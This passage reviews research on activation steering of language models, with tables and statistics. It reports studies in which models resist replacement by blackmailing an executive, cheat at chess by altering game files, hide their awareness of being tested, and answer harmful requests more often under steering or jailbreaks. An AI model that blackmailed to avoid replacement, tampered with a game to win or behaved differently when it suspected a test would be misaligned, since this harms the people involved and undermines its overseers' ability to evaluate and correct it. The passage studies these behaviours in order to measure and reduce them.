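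In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua raised a related concern about Claude Opus 4.5, where steering also reduced stated awareness but hardly changed misbehaviour. He recommended steering several layers until the model no longer mentioned tests. A reader objected that this might suppress the mentions without removing the awareness, and the later results for Claude Opus 4.6 somewhat support that objection.

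A control vector that seems to have no effect when a trait is near its floor can have a large effect in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the steering method on the open model GLM-5, using a blackmail scenario. According to Smith's AI-generated news article, *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, a vector built from sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness. Subtracting the book vector typically led to blackmail, while adding it led to none. If the article is accurate, an unrelated vector is not a neutral baseline, and an effect has to exceed the spread of effects from many such vectors before it counts as evidence about awareness.

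### A marker that can rise and fall

One way to avoid the floor is to train a model to show its awareness of being tested through a harmless behaviour that is easy to count. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* used the addition of type hints to Python code. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* used a section sign (§) that the model prints when it takes a prompt for a test. Before this training, Qwen3.5 27B printed the sign in under 1% of answers on every dataset. Afterwards, the rate ranged from 0% to 99.9% across datasets.

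The table shows the rates on six of the datasets when the researchers steered towards evaluation and towards deployment, meaning ordinary use. The changes in log-odds are calculated from those rates:

| Dataset | Baseline | Towards evaluation | Towards deployment | Change in log-odds (evaluation / deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SG-Bench Safety (safety) | 1.1% | 5.5% | 0.1% | +1.7 / −2.4 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% | +2.6 / −3.3 |
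| EvalAwareBench (signs of testing) | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% | +2.3 / −4.2 |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% | +1.2 / −3.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% | 0.0 / −1.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.6% | +1.1 / −3.5 |

On HarmBench, steering towards evaluation changed the rate by +35.8 percentage points and steering towards deployment changed it by −4.8, so steering towards evaluation looks about seven times as effective. In log-odds, steering towards deployment had the larger effect, although log-odds are rough for rates such as 0.2%. The two directions also used different layers and strengths, so the table compares two tuned interventions rather than one intervention applied in opposite directions.

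Steering towards evaluation did not change how often the model printed the sign on BIG-Bench Hard, although the average baseline of 63.2% appears to leave plenty of room in both directions. The prompts begin with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts almost perfectly whether the model will print the sign. The baseline is therefore mostly an average of prompts near 100% and prompts near 0%, which moderate steering can hardly move.

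A system prompt stating that the interaction was not an evaluation lowered the rate to below 1% on every dataset in the steering comparison. On MMLU, the prompt lowered it from 99.7% to 0.1%, while steering towards deployment lowered it only to 90.6%. The behaviour could therefore be suppressed, and the small fall under steering reflects the limits of this vector at the chosen strength, combined with a very high starting point.

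### Blackmail with room in both directions

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reports a steering experiment on an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that misbehaved often enough to measure both increases and decreases. In the scenario, the model learns from company emails that another system will soon replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. This version chose blackmail 22% of the time, so steering could lower the rate by up to 22 percentage points or raise it by up to 78. The released model rarely blackmails, so the same experiment on it could hardly have shown suppression.

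Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built a vector for each of 171 emotions by having the model write short stories about characters with that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text.

Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. Because the baseline rate had room to rise or fall, neither result required first training the model to misbehave. Both do depend on using the early version, and the same vectors could have a larger or smaller effect on the released model.

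A lower blackmail rate did not always mean that the model behaved better. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model exposed the affair to the whole company. This removed its leverage, so the measured rate fell even though its conduct was still harmful.

Replications on open models started from higher baselines. In *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, Gemma 3 12B chose blackmail in about two-thirds of runs on the same prompt, and a "desperate versus calm" direction moved the rate both up and down. This mid-range baseline reflects mixed responses to a single prompt, unlike the average on BIG-Bench Hard.

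*Gemotions* tested Gemma 4 31B, which chose blackmail in 86% of 100 unsteered runs. Adding desperation raised the rate to 89%, subtracting calm raised it to 91%, and adding calm lowered it to 82%. *Gemotions* attributes the limited range to the high baseline. That could explain the small increases, but adding calm lowered the rate by only 4 points when it could have fallen by 86. The results are in the expected direction but don't establish an effect, because even the difference between the highest and lowest rates falls just short of significance at the 5% level with 100 runs each.

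Researchers can also choose a prompt that makes the unsteered model show the trait some of the time. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* includes a game against a chess engine too strong to beat, in which the model can cheat by altering the game files. With the original prompts, Qwen3.6 27B either always cheated or almost never did. The researchers tried several other prompts on the unsteered model and kept one that produced some cheating. Steering towards a human grader then made fair play much more common, while steering towards an automated grader had no clear effect on cheating. Since they chose the prompt before steering, they did not select it for a favourable result.

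The same post shows how much a random vector can change a behaviour when its rate has room to move. A reader tested a single random vector, matched in length to the real one, on a scenario in which the model could leak company secrets. The model leaked them 94% of the time at a strength of −0.3 and 48% at +0.3, a difference of 46 points, compared with 58 for the real vector. In a scenario where the model could cause someone's death, the difference was 18 points for the random vector and 70 for the real one, which is much stronger evidence that the vector's direction matters.

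The random vector changes the log-odds of leaking by about 2.8. Spread evenly around a baseline of 0.1%, the same change would give rates of about 0.02% and 0.4%. A test with 100 answers at each setting would most likely find no cases at either, so the random vector would appear to have no effect.

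## Side effects on other behaviours, including those near zero

Steering a model towards one behaviour usually changes others. For example, a vector that makes a model more compliant with ordinary requests may also make it answer harmful ones. Such side effects matter most for behaviours that developers want to keep near zero, where a floor effect can hide them.

Suppose a vector happens to add 2 to the log-odds of some harmful behaviour, and an experimenter looks for that behaviour in 100 steered answers:

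| Baseline | After steering | Extra cases per 100 answers | Chance of seeing no cases in 100 steered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.1% | 38 | practically 0% |
| 1% | 6.9% | 5.9 | 0.07% |
| 0.1% | 0.73% | 0.63 | 48% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.06 | 93% |

The change would be obvious from a baseline of 50%. If the baseline is 0.1%, the rate of harmful answers rises only to about 0.73%, so an experimenter who samples 100 answers will see no harmful ones about half the time, and the few that do appear will be weak evidence of a change. A result of 0 in 100 without steering and 6 in 100 with it would be statistically significant, but the chance of getting six harmful answers is about 1 in 9,000. The change could still matter in use, because the number of harmful answers in a million would rise from about 1,000 to 7,300.

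Sampling more answers helps, as it does when testing suppression. The alternative is to use prompts that have a reasonable chance of eliciting the behaviour.

### Sixty-seven behaviours on three models

Ong, Sim and colleagues chose their prompts this way for *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the largest study of side effects discussed here. They steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B towards and away from many behaviours, and measured the effects on all 67 behaviours on their list, which range from using analogies and writing unit tests to showing empathy and refusing borderline requests.

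They wrote six sets of prompts: ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight"), coding problems, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing tasks and borderline-harmful requests. They explain that a judge cannot see many behaviours in answers to neutral prompts, so each prompt had to create an opportunity for the behaviours without asking for them. For example, a refusal prompt makes refusal a plausible response without telling the model to refuse.

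Next they set the doses, expressed as a fraction of the typical size of the activations at the steered layer. For each vector they looked for the widest range, positive and negative, in which every sampled answer stayed coherent. An answer failed if it was too repetitive, or if its surprise score under the unsteered model was more than 20% above that of normal text. The limits lay between ±0.008 and ±0.06 for the smaller Gemma model, ±0.02 and ±0.1 for the larger one, and ±0.3 and ±0.8 for Qwen. Because the ranges differ so much, Ong and colleagues compare the sizes of side effects only within a model.

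The measurement used 16 prompts from each set, 96 in all. For every prompt they sampled four answers at each of five doses, and a judge model rated each answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They fitted a straight line to each prompt's scores. They then averaged the 96 slopes and multiplied the average by the width of the dose range to get the change in score from the lowest dose to the highest. This took about 128,000 answers per model.

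Ong and colleagues counted a side effect as real if the 96 slopes differed from zero by more than chance would explain, after correcting for multiple tests. Each Gemma model had 3,432 pairs of steered and affected behaviours, so an ordinary test at the 5% level would flag about 170 of them even if steering had no side effects. To correct for this, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged pairs below 5%.

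A third of the pairs in Gemma 3 4B passed, and about half in the other two models, so each vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model offer more unrequested help. Random directions changed scores by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual dose, but that control covered six measurements and one random seed.

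The smallest change the study could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, which is fine enough for common behaviours but coarse for rare and serious ones. If steering moved one answer in 100 from the lowest rating to the highest, the average score would rise by only 0.03. The detection limit would be lower for a behaviour whose scores hardly vary, but an effect this small could still go undetected.

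Averaging over the six sets can also make a side effect look small. Suppose steering raises refusal by 0.6 points on the 16 borderline-harmful prompts and has no effect on the other 80, where there is nothing to refuse. The average increase is 0.10, about the smallest change the study can typically detect. Separate results for each prompt set would show the 0.6-point increase, but they are noisy. In Gemma 3 4B, the differences between prompt sets for the same pair of behaviours correlated at only 0.28 between two halves of the data.

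When steering behaviour A changed behaviour B and steering B also changed A, the two changes had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Headroom cannot explain these reversals, though it may affect which pairs are counted, because a pair drops out if a floor hides either effect. The reversals also rule out forecasting side effects from how similar two vectors are, because that similarity is the same in both directions.

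### Whether headroom explains the size of a side effect

The size of a side effect depended mainly on which behaviour was affected. The affected behaviour explained 45%, 34% and 49% of the variance in size across the three models, while the steered behaviour explained 8%, 15% and 5%.

Limited room to move on the scale could account for part of this. Suppose a vector can move a score by 0.4 points in each direction from the middle of the scale, a change of 0.8 from the lowest dose to the highest. If the unsteered score is at the minimum of 1, negative doses cannot lower it, and the change is 0.4 at most. A behaviour that starts near either end would show smaller side effects whichever vector was used, which is the pattern in the data.

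This remains an inference. Ong and colleagues write of side effects that "the operating point governs their magnitude", but they do not report baselines for the individual behaviours or test whether baselines predict size. In their closest test, they added each behaviour's headroom to a forecast that ranks side effects from the most negative to the most positive. This did not improve the forecast, and in three of six comparisons it made the forecast significantly worse. Headroom might still predict size, because the ranking also depends on which way a behaviour will move, which headroom does not indicate.

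Another result fits the headroom explanation a little better. Ong and colleagues divided the behaviours into thirds by how much room they had to move. In the third with the least room, the forecast's rank correlation with the measured side effects was 0.14 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.21 in Qwen, compared with 0.22 and 0.27 over all 67 behaviours. Lack of room could explain this drop, because it would shrink the side effects, and smaller effects are harder to rank.

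Other factors may also explain why some behaviours move more than others. A single pattern, running from brief answers to elaborate ones, explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Giving examples and volunteering help are part of this pattern, so almost any vector that lengthens answers will change them. In the Gemma models, refusal and the other main safety behaviours depended much less on it. The judge may also be more sensitive to some behaviours than to others. When one of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge met the researchers' standard for only four.

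Ong and colleagues have already collected between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers per model and scored them on every behaviour. Using these scores to compare each behaviour's average side effect with the distance from its unsteered score to the ends of the scale would show how far headroom explains the side effects.

Their forecast uses the same unsteered answers. For each behaviour, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the judge's score from the activations at a later layer. They also fitted a linear map that predicts how a change at the steered layer will change the activations at that later layer. If v is the vector, W the map and r the probe, the predicted side effect is the dot product of Wv and r. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predictions, the predicted sign was correct in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common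 sign.

Floor effects also limit the method, because a probe is trained to detect a behaviour using answers that show it to different degrees. If the unsteered model never shows the behaviour, the probe can't be trained. The main results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably, and the rarest behaviours are the most likely to be missing.

### Harmful answers on plain requests and under attack

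Developers may not think to check safety when they steer for an unrelated purpose. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three chat models either to comply more readily with harmless requests or to answer in JSON, a data format. They then measured how often the models gave harmful answers to 400 harmful requests, first as plainly worded requests and then with a jailbreak attack. The log-odds here are calculated from the published rates:

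| Model and steering | Requests | Unsteered | Steered | Change (points) | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | Plain | 4% | 36% | +32 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, compliance | Under attack | 73% | 93% | +20 | +1.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Plain | 0% | 11.5% | +11.5 | at least about +2.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, JSON | Under attack | 77% | 88.8% | +11.8 | +0.9 |

The Llama 3 figures come from an appendix; the main results give 2% and 38.5% for plain requests. The last column gives only a lower limit for Llama 2 on plain requests because the baseline was zero. By the rule of three, zero cases in 400 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.75%.

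The damage was visible on plain requests as well as under attack, despite the floor, because the shifts were large enough to lift the rates well clear of zero. A weaker vector's damage could have gone undetected on plain requests. Starting from 0.1%, a shift of 0.9 in log-odds would raise the rate of harmful answers to about 0.25%, and a test of 400 plain requests would still produce none more than a third of the time. Under attack, a shift of that size raised the rate by almost 12 percentage points.

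Combining steering with an attack gave the highest rates, but steering did not add more under attack than it did on plain requests. In Llama 3, the attack alone raised the log-odds by about 4.2 and steering alone by 2.6. If the two increases had simply added up, the combined rate would have been about 97%, but it was 93%. Xiong and colleagues describe steering as a "force multiplier" for attacks, but these data do not demonstrate amplification. They cannot exclude it either, because the ceiling at 100% makes any further amplification hard to see.

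Two other attacks on Llama 2 left more room for change, succeeding 10% and 20% of the time without steering. Steering for compliance raised these rates to 20% and 34%. Each test had only 50 requests, so the increases amount to five and seven extra harmful answers, too few for either result to be convincing on its own.

The choice of judge can also create or remove a floor. On another set of harmful requests, compliance steering lowered Llama 3's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one classifier, and from 86% to 30% according to a different judge. The side effect is 14 points by the first measure and 56 by the second. By the classifier's count, refusals could not have fallen by more than 25 points. The changes still differ when expressed in log-odds (−1.0 and −2.7), so the two judges must also classify different answers as refusals.

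Unequal headroom also distorts comparisons between the intended benefit of steering and its side effects. Unsteered Llama 3 refused only 2 of 100 harmless requests, and steering reduced this to none. The benefit could not have exceeded 2 points, while the rate of harmful answers could have risen across almost the whole scale. Gemma 7B provides a fairer test of the benefit, because it refused 18 of 100 harmless requests before steering and one after.

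Vectors with no obvious link to safety give similar results. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a self-awareness vector raised harmful answers in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4% to 42%, and to 80% when simple attacks were added. Finding steering's share of that 80% would require comparing it with the unsteered model's rate under the same attacks, not with the 4%. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that even a vector for shorter answers raised the average rate of harmful answers in Qwen2.5 7B. The unsteered rates ranged from 2.4% to 44.4%, so at least some of the tests could detect a moderate side effect.

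Ordinary checks can miss damage to other behaviours. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied steering that reduces excessive refusal or unfaithful answers. They checked whether it preserved fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserved closely related behaviour, and whether that behaviour survived a change in the kind of prompt. Steering largely passed the first two checks and consistently failed the last. A floor effect would produce this pattern if the model were so far from complying with the usual harmful requests that steering could not make it comply. Alternatively, the vector may act differently on unfamiliar prompts. Distinguishing these explanations requires the baseline and the change in log-odds for each kind of prompt.

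### Random directions at large doses

Some of the danger may come from disturbing the model in any direction, even a random one. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered several models in random directions and found that harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and prompt. The later conference version gives a range of 1% to 13%.

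This seems to conflict with Ong and colleagues' finding that random directions changed almost nothing, but the two studies used very different doses and measured different outcomes. Korznikov and colleagues added vectors between 0.75 and 2 times as large as the typical activation. Ong and colleagues' usual dose in Gemma 3 4B was 0.02, and 7.5 times that is only 0.15. Korznikov and colleagues counted harmful answers to harmful requests, while Ong and colleagues averaged ratings on a four-point scale.

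Korznikov and colleagues could measure small increases from zero because their experiment was large. In the main test they applied 1,000 random directions to each of 100 harmful requests, so an average rate of 1% would mean about 1,000 harmful answers. The average rates in the first version of the paper were 17% for Llama 3 8B and 10% for Qwen2.5 7B. The unsteered baseline is less certain because the models gave only one fixed answer per request, and zero harmful answers to 100 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

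The same study also tested 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, most of which represented harmless concepts. Steering with a feature produced harmful answers to 11% of requests on average. The worst feature did so for 49 of the 100 requests, while 332 features did so for fewer than five. If a feature's true rate were 4%, a developer who tested it on 20 requests would see no harmful answers 44% of the time. Different features also affected different requests, so testing a new vector on a few standard requests cannot show that it is safe.

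The judge counted incoherent answers as safe, so at large doses the reported compliance rates understate how often the model complied when its answers were coherent. The rates are still high enough that a safety comparison needs random vectors of the same size as a control.

### Ability tests that cannot fall

A test of ability has a floor too, and it usually lies above zero. On a question with m options, a model that knows nothing still guesses correctly 1/m of the time. If K is the share of questions to which it knows the answer, and it guesses the rest, its expected score is

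K + (1 − K)/m

On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that can answer 80% of the questions and picks at random on the rest scores about 85%. If steering halved the share it can answer, its score would drop to 55%. On a harder test where the model can answer only 5%, it scores 28.75%, and losing all of that ability would lower its score by only 3.75 points. An experimenter who used only the harder test could report that steering does not harm reasoning, even if it had removed all the reasoning the test could measure.

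*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) contains a possible floor effect. The paper tested five steering methods on three small models, with 17 datasets covering safety and reasoning. Steering the models towards answering harmful requests substantially changed almost every kind of behaviour. The exception was performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. Models of 2 to 8 billion parameters often score not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores may have had little room to fall. The published results do not test this explanation.

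The model had to give its answer in a single token, and anything other than a valid letter counted as wrong. If steering had badly disrupted the format, the score could have fallen below the 25% floor. A flat score is therefore fair evidence that the models could still answer in the required form, but not that they kept their knowledge. Scores on the easier ARC-Challenge questions had more room to fall, and the typical change across all the reasoning tests was under 2 points, which is better evidence that steering left simple reasoning intact.

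An easy test can hide a loss of ability. If a model scores 100% on simple sums, steering may remove its ability to solve harder ones without lowering its score. The most informative ability tests have baseline scores well above guessing and well below perfect.

Siu and colleagues summarise side effects in one number, which they call entanglement:

entanglement = √( (1/n) × Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

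Here n is the number of datasets outside the one being steered. Squaring treats gains and losses alike, which suits a measure of unintended change. It also gives most weight to the tests whose scores have the most room to change. If steering lowers the log-odds of good behaviour by 1 on two tests with baselines of 50% and 99%, the scores fall by 23.1 and 1.7 percentage points, and the entanglement is 16.4. If both baselines are 99%, the same shift in log-odds gives an entanglement of 1.7.

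Siu and colleagues' ranking of behaviours may partly reflect how much room each had to change. Social behaviours such as sycophancy changed most, by up to 76% according to the later abstract of *SteeringSafety*, and commonsense morality fell by up to 26%. Political views moved as far as 21% to the right in one case and 19% to the left in another. When a political question has two answers, a model's responses can shift either way unless it nearly always picks the same one. Bias improved by less than 20% even when Siu and colleagues steered against it, and they suggest that the models' high baselines left little room for improvement.

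They also divide each method's success by its entanglement to measure improvement per unit of side effects. A method can score well on this ratio because its side effects are hidden. One method reached ratios of 7.05 and 8.70 for bias in two of the models, despite small improvements, because its entanglement was even smaller.

In their standard setting, Siu and colleagues rejected any vector that changed the model's next-word probabilities too much on the Alpaca instructions. Without this check, side effects often more than doubled. The check can detect changes that counting events would miss, because probabilities can shift even when no answer changes. But it covers only harmless instructions, so a vector could pass it and still weaken refusal on harmful ones.

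### Showing that a change is small

A non-significant result does not show that a side effect is absent. Ong and colleagues set every side effect that failed their significance test to zero, which keeps noise out of the matrix but also records undetected effects as absent. In Gemma 3 4B, a typical entry measured at 0.09 would become zero, although its 95% interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.17.

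Showing that a change is small requires an equivalence test. Researchers decide beforehand how large a change would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit in either direction. If only harm matters, the interval has to stay within the limit only on the harmful side, as in Raj's accuracy budgets.

Ong and colleagues applied this stricter standard in one analysis, which tested some developers' assumption that a vector is safe if it points in a different direction from the refusal vector. They correlated the vectors' similarity to the refusal vector with their measured effects on refusal. The correlations were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11, none clearly different from zero. The intervals excluded any positive correlation above 0.19, which is enough to reject the assumption as a useful safety check. But the lower bounds ranged from −0.39 to −0.47, so they could not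 establish that the correlation was practically zero.

Xiong and colleagues tried to repair their compliance vector by rebuilding it from a mixture of harmless requests with compliant answers and harmful requests with refusals. With the new vector, Llama 3 gave harmful answers to 5% of plain requests, compared with 4% unsteered and 36% with the original vector. The repair clearly removed most of the damage. But with 400 requests in each condition, the 95% interval for the remaining change from the unsteered rate runs from about −2 to +4 points, if one treats the two sets of answers as independent. Because the unsteered rate is so close to the floor, that interval includes anything from a modest improvement to a near doubling of the rate.

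By the rule of three, showing that a steered model gives harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 requests with no harmful answers. That bound applies only to the kind of request tested, so harmless answers to plain requests would not show that the rate is also this low for adversarial ones.

When a model scores near chance on an ability test, a small uncertainty in its score can mean a large uncertainty in its ability. For example, a model that knows 5% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest scores 28.75% on average. If steering changes 5% of its answers from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right on 448 questions, the size of Siu and colleagues' GPQA test, the score stays the same and the 95% confidence interval excludes a loss of more than about 3 points. But the model would lose only 3.75 points if it lost all its knowledge, so steering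 could still have removed up to about three quarters of what it knew.

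## How the studies report dose and response

Readers can check a steering result for a ceiling or floor only if the study reports the unsteered score, the doses and the number of broken answers. The table compares seven of the studies above with two from autumn 2026. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) steered models to rely on the prompt when it contradicted what the models had memorised. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) compared a new way of building vectors with six existing steering methods.

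| Study | Outcome | Baseline | Signs and doses | Unit of dose | Choice of dose | Uncertainty and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Average probability, 0 to 1 | Printed | Both; −1 and +1 in the main results | Coefficient | Same for every behaviour | General-ability tests |
| Tan and colleagues | Logit difference, no limits | Not part of the slope | Both; seven from −1.5 to 1.5 | Coefficient | Same for every dataset | Spread of slopes across questions |
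| Arditi and colleagues | Refusal and safety scores, 0 to 1 | Bars only | Down on harmful prompts, up on harmless ones | Direction erased or added | One strength | Limit on the change in next-word probabilities |
| Bas and Novak | Judge's score, 0 to 100 | Missing from the sweep | Up; 1 to 20 | Coefficient | Whole sweep plotted | Coherence and relevance scores |
| *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* | Judge's score, 1 to 4 | Not given for each behaviour | Both; five per vector | Fraction of typical activation size | Widest range with coherent text | Significance tests, coherence filter, random directions, 66 other behaviours |
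| Pinto | Refusal rate, 0 to 1 | Not in the main results table | One sign per test; at least five doses | Coefficient, with a different range for each model | Whole curve, with an upper limit | 95% intervals, coherence at each dose, random directions |
| Raj | Average probability, 0 to 1 | Printed for free text | Both; nine from −2 to 2 | Coefficient and fraction of typical activation size | Largest gain within an accuracy limit | 95% intervals, unfinished answers, control directions, ability tests |
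| Gupta and Gupta | Share of answers that follow the prompt | Printed | Up in the original model (10 to 40), down in trained ones | Coefficient, rescaled between model families | Largest that passes the side-effect checks | Paired tests, undecided answers, random directions, ability tests |
| Xenos and colleagues | Judge's score, 0 to 2 or 0 to 100 | Printed | Up; eleven from 0 to 1 | Fraction of each token's activation size | Best score, with a quality limit on two benchmarks | Fluency and relevance ratings, some by people |

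Six of the nine studies check text quality in some way. Four compare the steering vector with random vectors, and four steer in both directions on the same prompts. Only three report an unsteered baseline for the main outcome alongside their main results. The nine studies are not a random sample, so these counts are not a reliable estimate of how common each practice is in steering research.

### Units and rules for the dose

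The same coefficient can have a mild effect in one model and a severe one in another. Gupta and Gupta measured a typical activation size of 103.7 in Qwen2.5 and 26.7 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a dose of 20 is about 19% of a typical activation in Qwen but 75% in Llama. They report that doses sized for Qwen severely damaged Llama's text.

Expressing the dose as a fraction of the activation's size removes much, but not all, of this difference. When Pinto divided the chat midpoints from six tests by each model's activation size, the ratio of the largest to the smallest fell from 479 to 22. Without Gemma 3 12B, the ratio would have been 2.7, so the unit worked well for most of the models but badly for that one.

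The rule for choosing a dose can also change which vector looks strongest. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* reports the change in score across each vector's widest coherent range. Vectors with more side effects per unit of dose tended to get narrower ranges, so a vector with twice the side effects per unit and half the range of another would look equally disruptive. This measure suits a developer who will push every vector to its limit, but it would mislead one who applies the same dose to all of them. The paper also discloses that three vectors in the smallest model ran at 2.5 times the highest dose that a later check found coherent.

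Xenos and colleagues chose their method's other settings by cross-validation, but on the personality and emotion benchmarks they picked the steering strength that scored best on the same prompts they reported results for. This gave every steering method an advantage over the unsteered model, so the comparison between methods is fairer than the comparison with no steering. On the personality benchmark, the two weakest methods raised the score by an average of 1% and 3%. Picking the best of several strengths could produce gains this small by chance.

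### What control directions and ability tests rule out

A random vector can disturb a model less than a real steering vector of the same length. At a dose of 30, Gupta and Gupta's real vector changed the model's next-word probabilities by 0.170 on KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, while random vectors of the same length changed them by 0.095. Some of a real vector's apparent advantage could therefore come from disturbing the model more.

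Raj tested this possibility with two further controls. He rebuilt each vector from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer counted as showing the behaviour. He also scaled random vectors until they changed next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the real vector did. The average gain stayed close to zero for these controls too, so the size of the disturbance does not explain his results.

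Raj limited the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks, then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on two tasks it didn't cover. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points. Although he used only 64 maths problems and the loss was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings, limiting the loss on some benchmarks evidently doesn't prevent losses on other tasks.

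### Four summaries of the same effect

The change in rate is the best summary for users, because it shows how many answers will differ. If steering lowers a harmful behaviour from 2% to 0.28%, about 17 fewer answers in 1,000 are harmful, however strong or weak the vector is. Changes in rate also express benefits and side effects in the same unit, but they are a poor way to compare vectors tested from different baselines.

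Log-odds and logit differences are better for that comparison, because a push of a given size produces the same change from any baseline. The log-odds of an observed rate are infinite at 0% and 100%, so statisticians often add half a case to each count. The corrected change can still look large when the evidence is weak. Going from no cases in 100 answers to three, for example, is a change of about +2.0, but a difference of three cases could easily arise by chance.

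Headroom-normalised gain is most useful when the remaining failures matter most. If steering raises the refusal of harmful requests from 95% to 99.3%, it removes 86% of the failures. The raw gain of 4.3 points understates this. The measure becomes erratic when the baseline has few failures. If the baseline is 98 refusals in 100, one more refusal gives a normalised gain of 0.5.

The midpoint dose does not depend on one strength that the experimenter happened to pick, but it leaves out how large the response is.

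The table applies these measures to three cases in which steering adds 2 to the log-odds. The midpoint column assumes that the curve would eventually reach 100% and that one unit of dose is the amount that adds 2 to the log-odds. The last column gives the percentage increase, which some papers use instead.

| Baseline | After steering | Change (points) | Headroom-normalised gain | Midpoint dose | Percentage increase |
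|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13.1% | +11.1 | 0.11 | 1.97 | +555% |
| 50% | 88.1% | +38.1 | 0.76 | 0.55 | +76% |
| 95% | 99.3% | +4.3 | 0.86 | 0.36 | +4.5% |

The vector looks strongest at a baseline of 50% when its effect is measured in percentage points, at 95% when measured by normalised gain or midpoint dose, and at 2% when measured by percentage increase. The vector pushes equally hard at all three baselines, but only the change in log-odds reflects this.

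Normalising by headroom therefore overcorrects. For an upward push of k in log-odds from a baseline p, the normalised gain is

p(eᵏ − 1) / (1 + p(eᵏ − 1))

With k = 2, the share of the headroom used grows from almost zero at a very low baseline to about 0.86 at a baseline near 100%. Near the top of the scale, the push cuts the few remaining failures to about a seventh. Near the bottom, it makes a rare behaviour about seven times as common, which still uses little of the headroom.

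Normalising can reverse which direction of steering appears stronger. At a baseline of 95%, a downward push of 2 had about five times the effect of an upward one in percentage points, but its normalised gain is 0.24, against 0.86 for the upward push. The same reversal occurs in Panickssery and colleagues' corrigibility results for the smaller Llama 2 model. Subtracting the vector had the larger effect in both percentage points and log-odds, but adding it had the larger normalised gain (0.75 against 0.69).

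Log-odds are the best default for comparing vectors, as long as the text is coherent and the rates are based on more than a handful of cases. Papers should also report the two rates, because readers can use them to calculate every measure here except the midpoint dose.

### A recovery ratio and the rates behind it

A recovery ratio is a normalised gain that replaces the end of the scale with the result of another method. Gupta and Gupta compared steering with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers:

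recovery = (steered rate − unsteered rate) / (trained rate − unsteered rate)

One study used 137 questions that Qwen2.5 1.5B had answered correctly from memory, and put a passage giving a different answer in each prompt. The unsteered model followed the passage on 46.7% of the questions, the steered model on 58.4% and the DPO-trained model on 75.9%. Steering recovered 40.0% of the gain from training, since it added 16 questions and training added 40.

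The paper reports all three rates, so readers can calculate the gain in other ways. Steering raises the rate by 11.7 points, which is equivalent to 22% of the headroom or an increase of 0.47 in log-odds. In log-odds, steering recovers 37% of the gain from training, which is close to the published 40% because none of the rates is near 0% or 100%.

The percentage alone would be a poor guide to the size of the effect. One of the reinforcement-learning methods in the same study raised a related measure by an average of 0.6 points, with an interval that included zero. A vector that matched that gain would have a recovery of 100%.

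The 40.0% figure also comes from a dose of 30, which failed one of the study's own checks because its KL divergence of 0.170 exceeded the limit of 0.1. The largest tested dose that passed every check was 20, where steering recovered 35.0%. At that dose, steering helped on 10.2% of the questions and hurt on none. At 25, it helped on 11.7% and hurt on 1.5%. Gupta and Gupta do not give these shares for the dose of 30. Reporting both shares is useful because a net gain of 14 questions could mean that steering helped on 14 and hurt on none, or that it helped on 40 and hurt on 26.

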